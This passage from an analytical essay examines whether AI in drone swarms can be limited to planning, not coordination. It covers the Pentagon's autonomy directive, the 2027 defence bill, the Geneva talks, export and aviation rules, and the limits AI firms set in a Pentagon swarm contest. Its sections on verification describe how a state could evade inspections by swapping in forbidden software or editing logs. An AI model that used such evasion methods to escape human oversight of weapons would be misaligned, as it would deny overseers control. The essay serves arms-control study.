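strikes, with 1.4 expected deaths instead of four, and the same chance of success. The fixed plan would kill between two and three more people on average. It is no defence of the ban to say that an army is less responsible for deaths it fails to prevent, because the navy's own drones would cause these deaths.

But an operator could get the same result by watching each strike before deciding whether to order another, as reading (b) would allow. The benefit comes from checking between strikes, which requires autonomous coordination only if the operator can't see the result or the truck would escape during the wait. The software also has to recognise a destroyed radar. Otherwise, all four drones would strike and the benefit would be lost.

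ARI considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a weapon that depends on a person may become useless without a link. It also points out that once the link is lost, nobody can stop an autonomous weapon's mistake. If drones could hold a position under jamming only by coordinating with each other, a ban might mean sending infantry instead, and an army would owe those soldiers a good reason for the extra risk to their lives.

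So far there is little evidence of how many lives coordination would save. CSIS reported a large improvement in Ukrainian hit rates, but it came from software that helps a single drone navigate, which the limit would allow. An army that wants an exception for armed drones should therefore have to show that coordination would reduce expected harm in a particular use, and that an operator could not make the same decisions in time.

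## Where laws, treaties and contracts already draw a line

No rule in force requires an army to show that before its drones coordinate. Most existing rules restrict engagement but let drones divide the work among themselves beforehand. An American export rule does mention swarming, and a civil aviation rule limits how many drones one person may fly. Several AI companies have also set limits, which became public through a $100 million Pentagon contest in 2026.

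| Instrument | Where its line falls | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Engagement | The US military, which can waive or rewrite it | 2023 text; update overdue |
| House committee's clause in the 2027 defence bill | Planning | The Pentagon, if it becomes law | Not law |
| Senate committee's clauses in the same bill | Engagement | The Pentagon, if they become law | Not law |
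| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Engagement | Nobody yet | Expert work until 2028 |
| US–China understanding | Military decisions made with AI | Nobody, as a matter of law | No published text |
| US Munitions List, Category VIII(h)(12) | Coordination | Exporters | In force |
| US civil rule on small drones | Number of drones per pilot | Civil pilots | In force, with waivers |
| AI companies' limits | Different for each company | At most, the parties to a contract | Contest unfinished |

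### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them.

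The four drones that converged on the radar truck in the fishing port would probably count as semi-autonomous, since a person had selected the truck. The classification does not depend on how many drones attack or how the software decides which ones go. If the software could add a fifth truck that nobody had selected, the same drones would count as an autonomous weapon. The directive's general requirement for appropriate human judgment applies in both cases, but the senior review would not cover the change that raised the expected deaths in the port from one to four.

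Whether a group of drones counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on who picks the target, as a Pentagon experiment of January 2026 shows. In a video of it, a leader drone and three followers strike three simulated tanks within seconds. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the narrator says that the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said that a human operator had designated the targets. The drones coordinated in the same way on either account, but the weapon was autonomous if the narrator was right and semi-autonomous if Auterion was.

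The experiment probably needed no senior review in either case. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the directive to reporters in 2023, said it does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. Breaking Defense noted at the time that even the most advanced American programmes were still in that phase.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt even after they leave it. One exemption covers supervised defences against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, such as the Patriot and Aegis systems in their automatic modes. In 2023 the Pentagon extended this exemption to networked defences whose supervisor is somewhere else. Such a weapon may fire even if the network has failed and no supervisor can see what it is doing. Another exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such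 as jammers.

The exemption that matters most for groups of drones covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. Kallenborn objected that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it, and that enemy tanks usually have people inside. The exemption is even vaguer for a group, because if one drone flies close to a tank column, an attack by the others might count as defending it.

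The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are. In the coastal search, only the drone with the missile would raise a question under it, even if the six camera drones repeatedly redivided the shore among themselves.

One requirement comes closer to the planning-only limit. If an uncrewed vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact, the weapon must not select targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Two jammed drones could still swap approved targets, but they could not add new ones. Weapons must also complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or get further operator input. That could prevent a drone from taking over a strike half an hour late, if the commander had set a time limit.

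The directive is internal policy rather than a law. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and Horowitz acknowledged that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on specific weapons, so outsiders can't tell how often it has used the review since. Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, said the directive "facilitates" their development as long as developers follow existing law and ethical principles.

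The 2023 version also requires weapon programmes to follow the Pentagon's general policy on responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors on how well the department does this. Officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the guidelines. This is a reason not to assume that programmes follow written policy, though it doesn't show that anyone evaded the senior review.

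### An update nobody has published

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the memorandum gave the secretary of defence 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have been public by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the one to go by.

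The order put a document that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls "relatively obscure" at the centre of an argument in Washington. A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) said the update might radically change the American approach.

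Analysts have proposed different changes. CSIS wants the directive to treat the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system, whatever vehicle delivers the explosive. That could bring a ship's computer under the directive if it chose targets for a group of armed drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing terms instead, because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised" and both with newer phrases such as "agentic warfare". Tighter definitions would help with cases like the January experiment. But as long as the definitions depend on target selection, drones that only divide approved work among themselves will remain under the lighter rules.

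### The 2027 defence bill

Congress sets much of American military policy in a yearly defence authorisation bill. The House and the Senate each write a version and then have to agree on one text. In 2026 the armed services committees of both chambers used the bill to propose limits on military AI, but their limits differed.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. The clause lists operational planning, along with developing targets, choosing weapons for them and recommending engagements.

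This would regulate the activity that the planning-only limit permits. A program that plans routes for eight armed drones could fall under the clause even if the drones never exchanged a message. Whether the clause would cover drones that coordinate is less clear. When two armed drones use an auction to settle which of them will take a second target, the software influences a use of force, but it acts without supporting or recommending a decision to anyone. A lawyer could argue that the clause covers the ship's computer that advises an operator, but not drones that have no operator to advise.

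Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the House clause a "big change" and linked it to the war against Iran, in which the American military used AI to help plan strikes. A conventional planning staff includes many specialists who check one another's work. Clark said that software may take the same factors into account, but that it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wanted oversight by Congress, but worried that the restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the software improved.

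The Senate committee kept its attention on weapons. In the draft it finished on 10 June, it would write the directive's review process into law and say what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in practice. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a system would have to:

- let human operators supervise it, and give them adequate data to do so;
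- include a way to intervene or end its operation, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

Drones that coordinate could meet all of these conditions. A display of where every drone is going would help with supervision, and a stop command would count as a way to intervene. Swarmer's drones in Ukraine might have trouble meeting that last condition, because they can receive an order only once a minute. The duty to keep records covers only how a system picks targets, so an investigator might learn why the software marked the radar truck but find no record of why four drones went to it.

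In its draft, the committee also proposed collecting reports on failures and near misses, and banning AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It assigned the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies and recommended a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

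Neither committee's proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions of the bill that day, with differences still to settle. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps some ideas from the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cyber and information technology, such as regional hubs for testing weapons and better protection of weapons against hacking.

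No section heading in the bill's titles on procurement and research mentions Directive 3000.09 or AI for operational planning. The planning clause could still be elsewhere in the bill, since these bills often place rules on AI under other titles. Most of the headings that concern autonomy suggest expanding its use. They include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, and a plan for reconnaissance formations built around drones.

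### What Geneva decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that the states will not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding until the drafting is over.

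Most participating governments wanted a binding protocol, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the law of war already governs these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were looking at a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention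 of prohibitions. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The conference's Swiss president defended the result as a "significant step forward", given that consensus ruled out a treaty mandate. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, thinks its supporters will now have to work outside the convention. A group of countries did this after the convention produced only modest limits on landmines in 1996, negotiating a separate ban on anti-personnel mines and signing it the following year. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might also lack the countries with the largest drone programmes.

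The version of the experts' draft that their chair circulated in May 2025 defines an autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of "one or more weapons and technological components" that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Several drones and the software that links them could therefore count as one weapon. But the drones would have to select and engage targets without a person, so three drones that divide three tanks among themselves after an operator has chosen the tanks would probably fall outside the definition. The draft also proposes limits on the duration, area and scale of an operation. A limit on scale could restrain a group whose members converge on one place, but only if the group counted as an autonomous weapon.

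An instrument of this kind would come from the law of war, so it would do little about police using drones to close off the streets around a protest. Directive 3000.09 would not help either, because it governs the American military.

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this. The United States and China had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule about "military decisions" could in principle cover everything from a flight plan to a missile launch, but without a text it is unclear whether a human would have to approve each change or only launch the drones.

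### Export and aviation rules

The clearest legal line drawn at coordination between drones is in the US Munitions List, which sets out the military items and technology that companies need a State Department licence to export. Category VIII(h)(12) covers flight control and vehicle management systems for drones "with swarming capability". It describes these as drones that interact with each other to avoid collisions and stay together or, if they carry weapons, to coordinate targeting.

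That wording draws some of the same distinctions as the planning-only limit. Shahed-style drones and light-show drones have no swarming capability under it because they don't interact. The three quadcopters that stayed together by following Reynolds's movement rules seem to qualify, even without weapons.

The two lines differ in other places. An exporter might argue that the entry does not apply to unarmed drones that hold an auction and then spread out along a coast, because they coordinate but don't stay together. The entry also might not cover a ship's computer that reassigns armed drones, which reading (c) of the limit would allow, since the drones themselves don't interact. The phrase "coordinate targeting" could cover drones that decide which of them will hit which approved tank, even if they don't choose the targets. Exporters who are unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling.

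The entry has the force of law, and exporters who ignore it risk criminal penalties. But it restricts only who may receive the technology, so the US military can use as many swarms as it likes, and the State Department can license sales to allies. It also doesn't cover a swarm that another country builds without American parts or know-how. For the planning-only limit, it is useful mainly as evidence that lawyers can define coordination without relying on the word "AI".

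In US civil aviation law, section 107.35 of the rules for small drones bars anyone from flying, or acting as pilot in command or observer for, more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this rule, and operators of light shows rely on such waivers.

The rule does not depend on how the drones decide where to go. One surveyor flying two camera drones on fixed, separate routes needs a waiver, but two surveyors with one drone each do not, even if the drones swap fields with each other, as long as each pilot can direct the aircraft when safety requires it. That makes sense for preventing collisions and accidents on the ground, but as a limit on coordination it would forbid some of the safest uses and leave some of the riskier ones unrestricted.

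Regulators are also moving from the count to other approaches. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, in which people would supervise fleets of highly automated aircraft rather than steer them. European Union rules define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene in the flight, and exclude such operations from the category of low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. A group of drones that redivides its work is not autonomous under this definition if a pilot is watching and able to take over.

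### The contest for swarm software

Companies can refuse work that the law allows, and several set limits on what they would do in the $100 million Pentagon contest. What Bloomberg has called a drone swarm contest is the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. The prize, sponsors and January 2026 launch all match, and Bloomberg quotes a remark about "the lethality and effectiveness of these systems" that also appears in the announcement from DIU, the Pentagon unit that works with technology companies.

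The guidance for companies, as quoted by Breaking Defense, gives examples of plain-English orders the software must follow. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The planning-only limit could allow the second order under any reading, if a person had also approved what each vehicle would do once the threat crossed the line.

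The software must also turn an order into a detailed plan and adapt the plan to new information without asking for instructions. It has to work when the radio link comes and goes, and may eventually have to run in the field with no outside connection. This would fit the limit only under reading (c) if the software ran on a ship's computer, and would not fit it under any reading if the software ran aboard one of the drones. To address one danger of a failing link, the guidance requires the display to show operators realistically when they can reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control".

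The organisers planned five phases over about six months. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the first involved only software, while later ones called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A company that entered to work on translating orders could therefore be working on finding and striking targets some months later.

### Where the companies stopped

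OpenAI set the narrowest limit. Its technology would translate spoken orders but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets, according to two people who spoke to Bloomberg Law. Two of the winning bids named OpenAI as a partner. In one, led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, OpenAI's model would be used in "mission control". Bloomberg reviewed that submission, so this part of the account is better supported than the rest. A spokesperson said on the record that any support would stay within OpenAI's usage policies.

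The limit applied only to OpenAI's component, and another company's software in the same bid would still coordinate the drones. Translation also carries some risk, since a misread boundary would go to every drone at once.

Anthropic drew a different line in its proposal, which would have used Claude both to translate the commander's intent and to coordinate the fleet, with human oversight and without AI for targeting or weapons decisions. The company also offered the Pentagon a joint research programme on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. One person familiar with the proposal said Anthropic didn't think the work would cross its red line against "fully autonomous weapons", because a human could still monitor the system and stop it.

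The planning-only limit is stricter than that. Reading (b) requires approval of each change, which a stop button does not provide, so the proposal would fail it. The proposal could pass reading (c) if Claude ran on a computer outside the group and the drones sent one another no orders, but it is unclear from the public reports where Claude would have run. The Pentagon did not select the proposal, and Bloomberg could not find out why. Anthropic declined to comment.

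Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google won a place in the contest but told the government on 11 February that it would not continue, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw. A withdrawal is the simplest limit to verify from outside, because nobody needs to check what any component does. But outsiders can learn little from it about which part of the work Google would have accepted.

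SpaceX and its AI company xAI stayed in the competition and reportedly set no comparable limit. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes them as working together across the entire project. Elon Musk, who leads both, signed a 2015 open letter warning of the dangers of autonomous weapons. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they were concerned about putting generative AI into weapons, and stressed that it should only translate commands, not control how drones behave. This would apply roughly the limit OpenAI had accepted for itself to the whole competition.

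Most of these details come from people Bloomberg did not name, and they describe proposals that can change during negotiations, not signed contracts. A usage policy binds a customer only if the contract includes it, and the company can usually rewrite the policy.

The government has also resisted limits set by suppliers. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon maintained that it may use commercial AI in any way US law allows, regardless of the maker's guidelines. In late February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from commercial activity with Anthropic. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement would require "human responsibility for the use of force". That phrase does not rule out drones that coordinate themselves, because a commander can be responsible for a group of drones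 that divides the work itself. Crowell & Moring reports that NSPM-11 has since directed agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. A supplier that insisted on writing the planning-only limit into a contract might therefore lose the contract.

The contest was still running ten months after its launch. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reproduces a release of 19 November 2026 in which the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. A Navy SEAL who helps run the programme said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The Pentagon named no winners and did not say which decisions the operator approves and which the vehicles make among themselves. It will publish the results when the contest ends.

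## Whether the line between planning and coordination can hold

Even someone who could read the Pentagon's contest code might struggle to tell whether it broke the planning-only limit, because the three readings of the limit lead to different conclusions in ordinary situations.

### Five cases

Apart from avoiding collisions, no reading lets drones change one another's orders. The table shows who else could make the change in each case.

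| Situation | (a) AI plans only before launch | (b) A person approves each new plan | (c) A central planner may replan alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones move apart to avoid a collision | The drones themselves | The drones themselves | The drones themselves |
| Two drones divide the stretch of coast that a lost drone was searching | The operator, or a branch in the approved plan | The ship's computer, once the operator agrees | The ship's computer |
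| Five drones fly to five points that an operator marked on one tank | The operator matches drones to points | A computer matches them, once the operator agrees | A computer on the ground matches them |
| A drone switches to a target that another drone missed | The operator, or a branch in the approved plan | The ship's computer, once the operator agrees | The ship's computer |
| The ship's computer replans for the whole group every second | Nobody | The computer, with an approval every second | The computer |

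The exception for avoiding collisions seems right under every reading of the limit, but drones that avoid each other usually broadcast their positions. An army that kept the limit would therefore still be fitting its drones with the radios needed for coordination.

All three readings of the line between planning and coordination work well when a drone is lost, as long as the radio still works. But if the drones were searching for a swimmer and had lost contact with the ship, each reading would require them to leave the lost drone's area uncovered, unless the plan already said what to do when a drone is lost. That seems wrong, because two camera drones changing places would harm nobody.

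In the third case, Auterion's demonstration in Maryland, the limit looks arbitrary. The tank takes the same five hits whoever decides which drone goes to which point. Yet under every reading, the drones would be barred from deciding this among themselves, and under reading (a), even the operator's controller would be barred from deciding it once they were in the air.

Switching targets after a miss raises the opposite problem, because sending a second drone at a truck beside houses may double the expected civilian deaths. Reading (c) lets a computer order this without anyone weighing the extra harm, as in the fishing port. Reading (a) has a milder version of this problem, since a commander could approve a branch that sends drone 2 to drone 1's target if drone 1 misses, without adding up the expected deaths from both strikes.

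### When replanning becomes coordination

Suppose the ship's computer collects every drone's position, battery level and sightings once a second and sends back new orders. In a four-hour search it makes 14,400 plans, of which a person has approved only the first. The drones could reach the same assignments by holding an auction among themselves every second. In the earlier example with three drones and three areas, the Hungarian algorithm run on the ship and Bertsekas's auction run by the drones both produce the 17-minute plan. Someone watching from the fishing village could not tell which method the navy was using, so it is fair to ask why a rule should treat the two differently.

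In practice, a central plan is easier to stop and to investigate, and jamming leaves the drones with their last orders. But these differences don't give a person time to refuse a plan. The objection therefore succeeds against reading (c) but not against the other two, under which a person has agreed to whatever the drones are doing.

The line between planning and coordination can also blur before launch. Engineers have traditionally written the programs that control swarm robots before a mission. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) predicts that large general-purpose AI models will take on much of this work and also make decisions for swarms. A headquarters could have a model write an auction program overnight, in which drones bid for tasks among themselves, and ask a commander to approve it as the plan.

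One way to tell whether a commander has approved a plan or a method of coordination is to ask her where drone 5 will be at eight o'clock. If she has approved a plan, she can give an answer such as "on the northern beach, unless drone 4 fails", rather than only saying that it depends on what the drones agree.

### Planning is not always the safer side

Critics can also argue that the limit restricts the wrong activity, because an AI planner that picks the wrong targets could do more damage than drones that swap correctly chosen targets among themselves.

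*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares autonomous weapons with decision-support software, which gives people information or recommendations. It divides targeting into four stages: setting goals, listing targets and choosing weapons, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only during the attack. Decision-support software already helps to list targets, track them and assess the damage, and may one day help to set the goals.

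The two also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software does no harm until a person believes it and acts. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can erode this apparent advantage of planning tools by reducing the person to passively approving recommendations. The software then works in practice as an autonomous weapon. One of their examples is Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. People formally authorise each strike, but the system is reportedly designed for rapid recommendations, with little friction between recommendation and attack.

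Suppose an AI planner proposes 400 targets and routes overnight, and one officer has eight hours to review them, or 72 seconds per target. If 5 per cent of the targets are wrong and the officer catches half of those, ten wrong targets remain on the approved list. Under the planning-only limit, drones would still fly to all ten as ordered. Three drones that coordinate themselves, but only to decide which of them attacks which of three verified tanks, would be much safer.

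A rule also cannot rely on sorting products into two types. The Patriot air-defence system can either wait for its operator to fire or fire automatically. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category can depend on how an army configures and commands a system rather than on what the system is. Likewise, a drone planner that satisfies reading (b) with an approval button satisfies only reading (c) when the button is switched off.

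Planning and coordination are also subject to uneven legal review. States that have joined the relevant treaty must review whether new weapons are lawful. This requirement clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers software that only advises.

The planning-only limit adds a safeguard by keeping a person between the target list and the strike, so it takes two mistakes to cause harm. But this safeguard works only if that person can question, correct or ignore the list, which the limit can't guarantee. It would need a companion rule under which people supply the targets and software only plans how to reach them. The House committee's clause on operational planning in the 2027 defence bill is a step towards such a rule.

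At least one company seems to have restricted planning as well. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contract terms had forbidden using its AI to plan strikes.

### When there is no time to approve

Michael's account of the negotiations with Anthropic also contains the strongest military objection to human approval. In one scenario, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and only an AI-controlled laser can stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away and no person could respond safely in time. He says that Anthropic agreed to an exception for the drone attack and suggested that the Pentagon call whenever it needed another exception. Anthropic has called this account "patently false", according to Pirate Wires.

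Kallenborn makes a similar point about speed in *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* (Brookings, around 2021). A person typically takes 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, while a defence system from the German company Rheinmetall can react to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond.

The planning-only limit would not affect the laser, the grenade defence or a missile battery, because none of them is a group of vehicles that reassign one another. It would matter if the base defended itself with drones. Suppose twenty attackers approach, each equally likely to come through any of twenty sectors, and each sector has one interceptor that can stop one attacker. On average, about thirteen sectors will have at least one attacker. The interceptors in those sectors will stop one attacker each, and the other seven attackers will get through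 because some interceptors face two or more while others face none. Interceptors that divided the attackers among themselves could stop all twenty.

People on the base might die because of that difference. Reading (c) would remove most of the difference, since a computer at the base could assign the interceptors. A link of a few hundred metres would also be harder to jam than one of fifty kilometres. Under reading (b), the only practical solution would be an exception that let a commander authorise the defence in advance, for a set time and area.

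Michael also objects to exceptions. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he told Pirate Wires. This is a good argument against requiring officers to ask permission each time, but a weaker one against a written exception for a whole class of defences, such as the one the Pentagon's directive already makes for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

The objection is weaker for attacks. An army can often choose when to attack, and the biggest measured gains in Ukraine came from software that helps a single drone, which the limit allows. The limit would still make an attack less effective if jamming cut the link partway through. In the earlier example of 100 drones against 50 radars, coordination helped about as much as adding another hundred drones. A rich country could buy those extra drones, but a small country under invasion might not be able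 to, and could lose battles because of the limit.

### Cheating by software update

Even a country that liked the limit might refuse it for fear that its rivals would cheat. Cheating would be easy, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, because a "smart" weapon can look the same as a "dumb" one. If permitted and forbidden drones differ only in software, a country can pass an inspection and install the forbidden software once the inspectors have left. It could do this for a whole fleet far more quickly than it could build missiles.

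Nuclear inspectors had something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent test that experts on both sides would accept. (Good tests do not guarantee a treaty either. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.)

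### What inspectors could examine

A drone with no equipment for exchanging messages with other drones will have great difficulty coordinating with them. But the exception for avoiding collisions gives every drone a reason to carry a radio, and a message that gives a drone's position could easily include a bid in an auction, which needs only a drone number, a task number and a cost. Inspectors could insist on a fixed message format with no room for anything else, though they would have trouble confirming this if the messages were encrypted. They would also miss drones that had learned to coordinate by watching one another.

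Inspectors could read the onboard software and look for an auction or a rule for sharing tasks. Few armies would let a rival do this, because the code might reveal how to defeat the weapon. Reading the software would also help little with a learned policy, which contains no explicit rule to find. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence. Scharre and Lamberth mention possible ways to deal with software updates, such as monitoring the software continuously or building some functions into hardware, but they treat these as future developments.

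Inspectors could learn more from logs that record when each task or route changed and who approved the change. They could look for changes that nobody approved and for approvals that came too fast for a person to have considered them, such as twenty in ten seconds. But the army being inspected keeps the logs and could edit them. An attack drone also destroys its onboard log when it explodes, so inspectors would have to rely on the data it had already sent to the ground.

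Trials avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can watch what the drones do without knowing how the software works. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules based on behaviour that other countries can see, such as how close a robotic ship may come to another vessel. To test the planning-only limit, inspectors could remove a drone in flight and see whether the others covered for it without an order.

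If the remaining drones cover for a lost one, that alone would prove little, since the approved plan might contain a branch for the loss. But a group of eight drones can lose two in 28 different ways, and few plans would have a readable branch for each. If inspectors removed two at random and the rest divided both gaps sensibly, they would have good evidence of coordination. They would also have to jam the link to the operator, in case the drones coordinate only when that link fails. Even then, the owner could have loaded a compliant version of the software for the inspection.

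These checks are much more useful within one country than between rivals. An army's own auditors can read the code, keep their own copies of the logs and return without notice. A foreign inspector would have to rely mostly on trials and on what sensors could detect from a distance.

### Which arms limits have lasted

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity and found that a limit must be desirable and feasible to succeed. Countries must think the weapon more horrible than useful, and they must be able to agree on a clear line, keep to it and check whether others do.

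Whether a weapons ban holds depends most on the weapon's military value. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, at least for use against Christians, but it was widely used by the end of the twelfth century because it worked. By contrast, the modern ban on lasers that permanently blind people has held. Armies give up little by complying, since they may still use lasers that dazzle the enemy temporarily.

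Simple, complete bans have generally lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities failed in wartime. At the start of the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he feared Britain would bomb German cities in return. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain retaliated, and the restraint collapsed. Complicated rules did work in some missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but these had only two parties and applied to weapons in peacetime.

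Another difficulty is that the people who write the rules cannot foresee how the technology will develop. In 1899, countries banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not canisters, and Germany used this gap in the First World War. A ban on drones that "negotiate by radio" could fail in the same way if drones learned to coordinate by sight. Scharre and Lamberth think early rules are more likely to survive if they concern a weapon's intended purpose rather than its technical details.

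By these standards, the planning-only limit would make a weak treaty. Coordination is useful, many countries could develop it, and the limit would forbid only one way of combining drones, radios and AI that are otherwise allowed. Countries that feared swarms of small antipersonnel drones could instead ban all small armed drones, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest. That ban would be easier to check because the hardware is visible, but Ukraine and Russia seem very unlikely to accept it now.

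A country could still hold its own forces to the limit even if a rival did not. This could be worth doing, because in the incident at the reef, restraint by one side was enough to stop the escalation. The danger also depends on how much a rival gains by cheating. If coordination is worth about as much as doubling the fleet, a country that keeps the limit can protect itself by buying more drones, but if coordination is worth ten times as much, few governments will keep the limit in a war.

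### Narrower rules

Some of the problems with limiting AI to planning come from trying to control how drones make decisions. A commander could instead restrict the area, the time and the number of drones, for example by authorising only one strike in the fishing port, and let the drones decide the rest.

Blanchard and Bruun list limits on duration, area and types of target among the usual ways to control autonomous weapons. Other countries can also check compliance with some of these limits, since counting drones by radar is easier than inspecting their software. But the limits lose their value if the commander sets them too broadly. If a commander allowed fifty armed drones to operate over a whole city for a day, nobody could predict from those limits what would happen there.

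A second possibility is to forbid only reassigning targets. Drones could redivide a search, hold a formation and time their arrival, but neither the drones nor a central computer could send a weapon to a different target without a person's approval. This gives better results in the five cases than any reading of the full limit. Camera drones could cover for one that was lost, and five drones could divide five marked points on one tank among themselves. A drone would need a person's approval to attack a target that another had missed.

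Armies might also find a ban on target reassignment easier to accept than the full limit. Kallenborn points out in Brookings that the treaty on antipersonnel landmines left out anti-vehicle mines, and that a more precise treaty on autonomous weapons might let military powers keep what they most fear giving up. But the ban would be just as hard to verify as the full limit, and it would not restrict unarmed police drones that follow someone across a city or close off the exits from a protest.

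A third approach is to keep the limit but exempt unarmed or defensive drones. Exempting unarmed drones would solve the problem of the swimmer. But it would also let companies develop and sell the coordination software, and a soldier can attach a grenade to a camera drone in minutes. The exemption would therefore have to depend on what a drone carries on each mission, with a new check whenever that changes.

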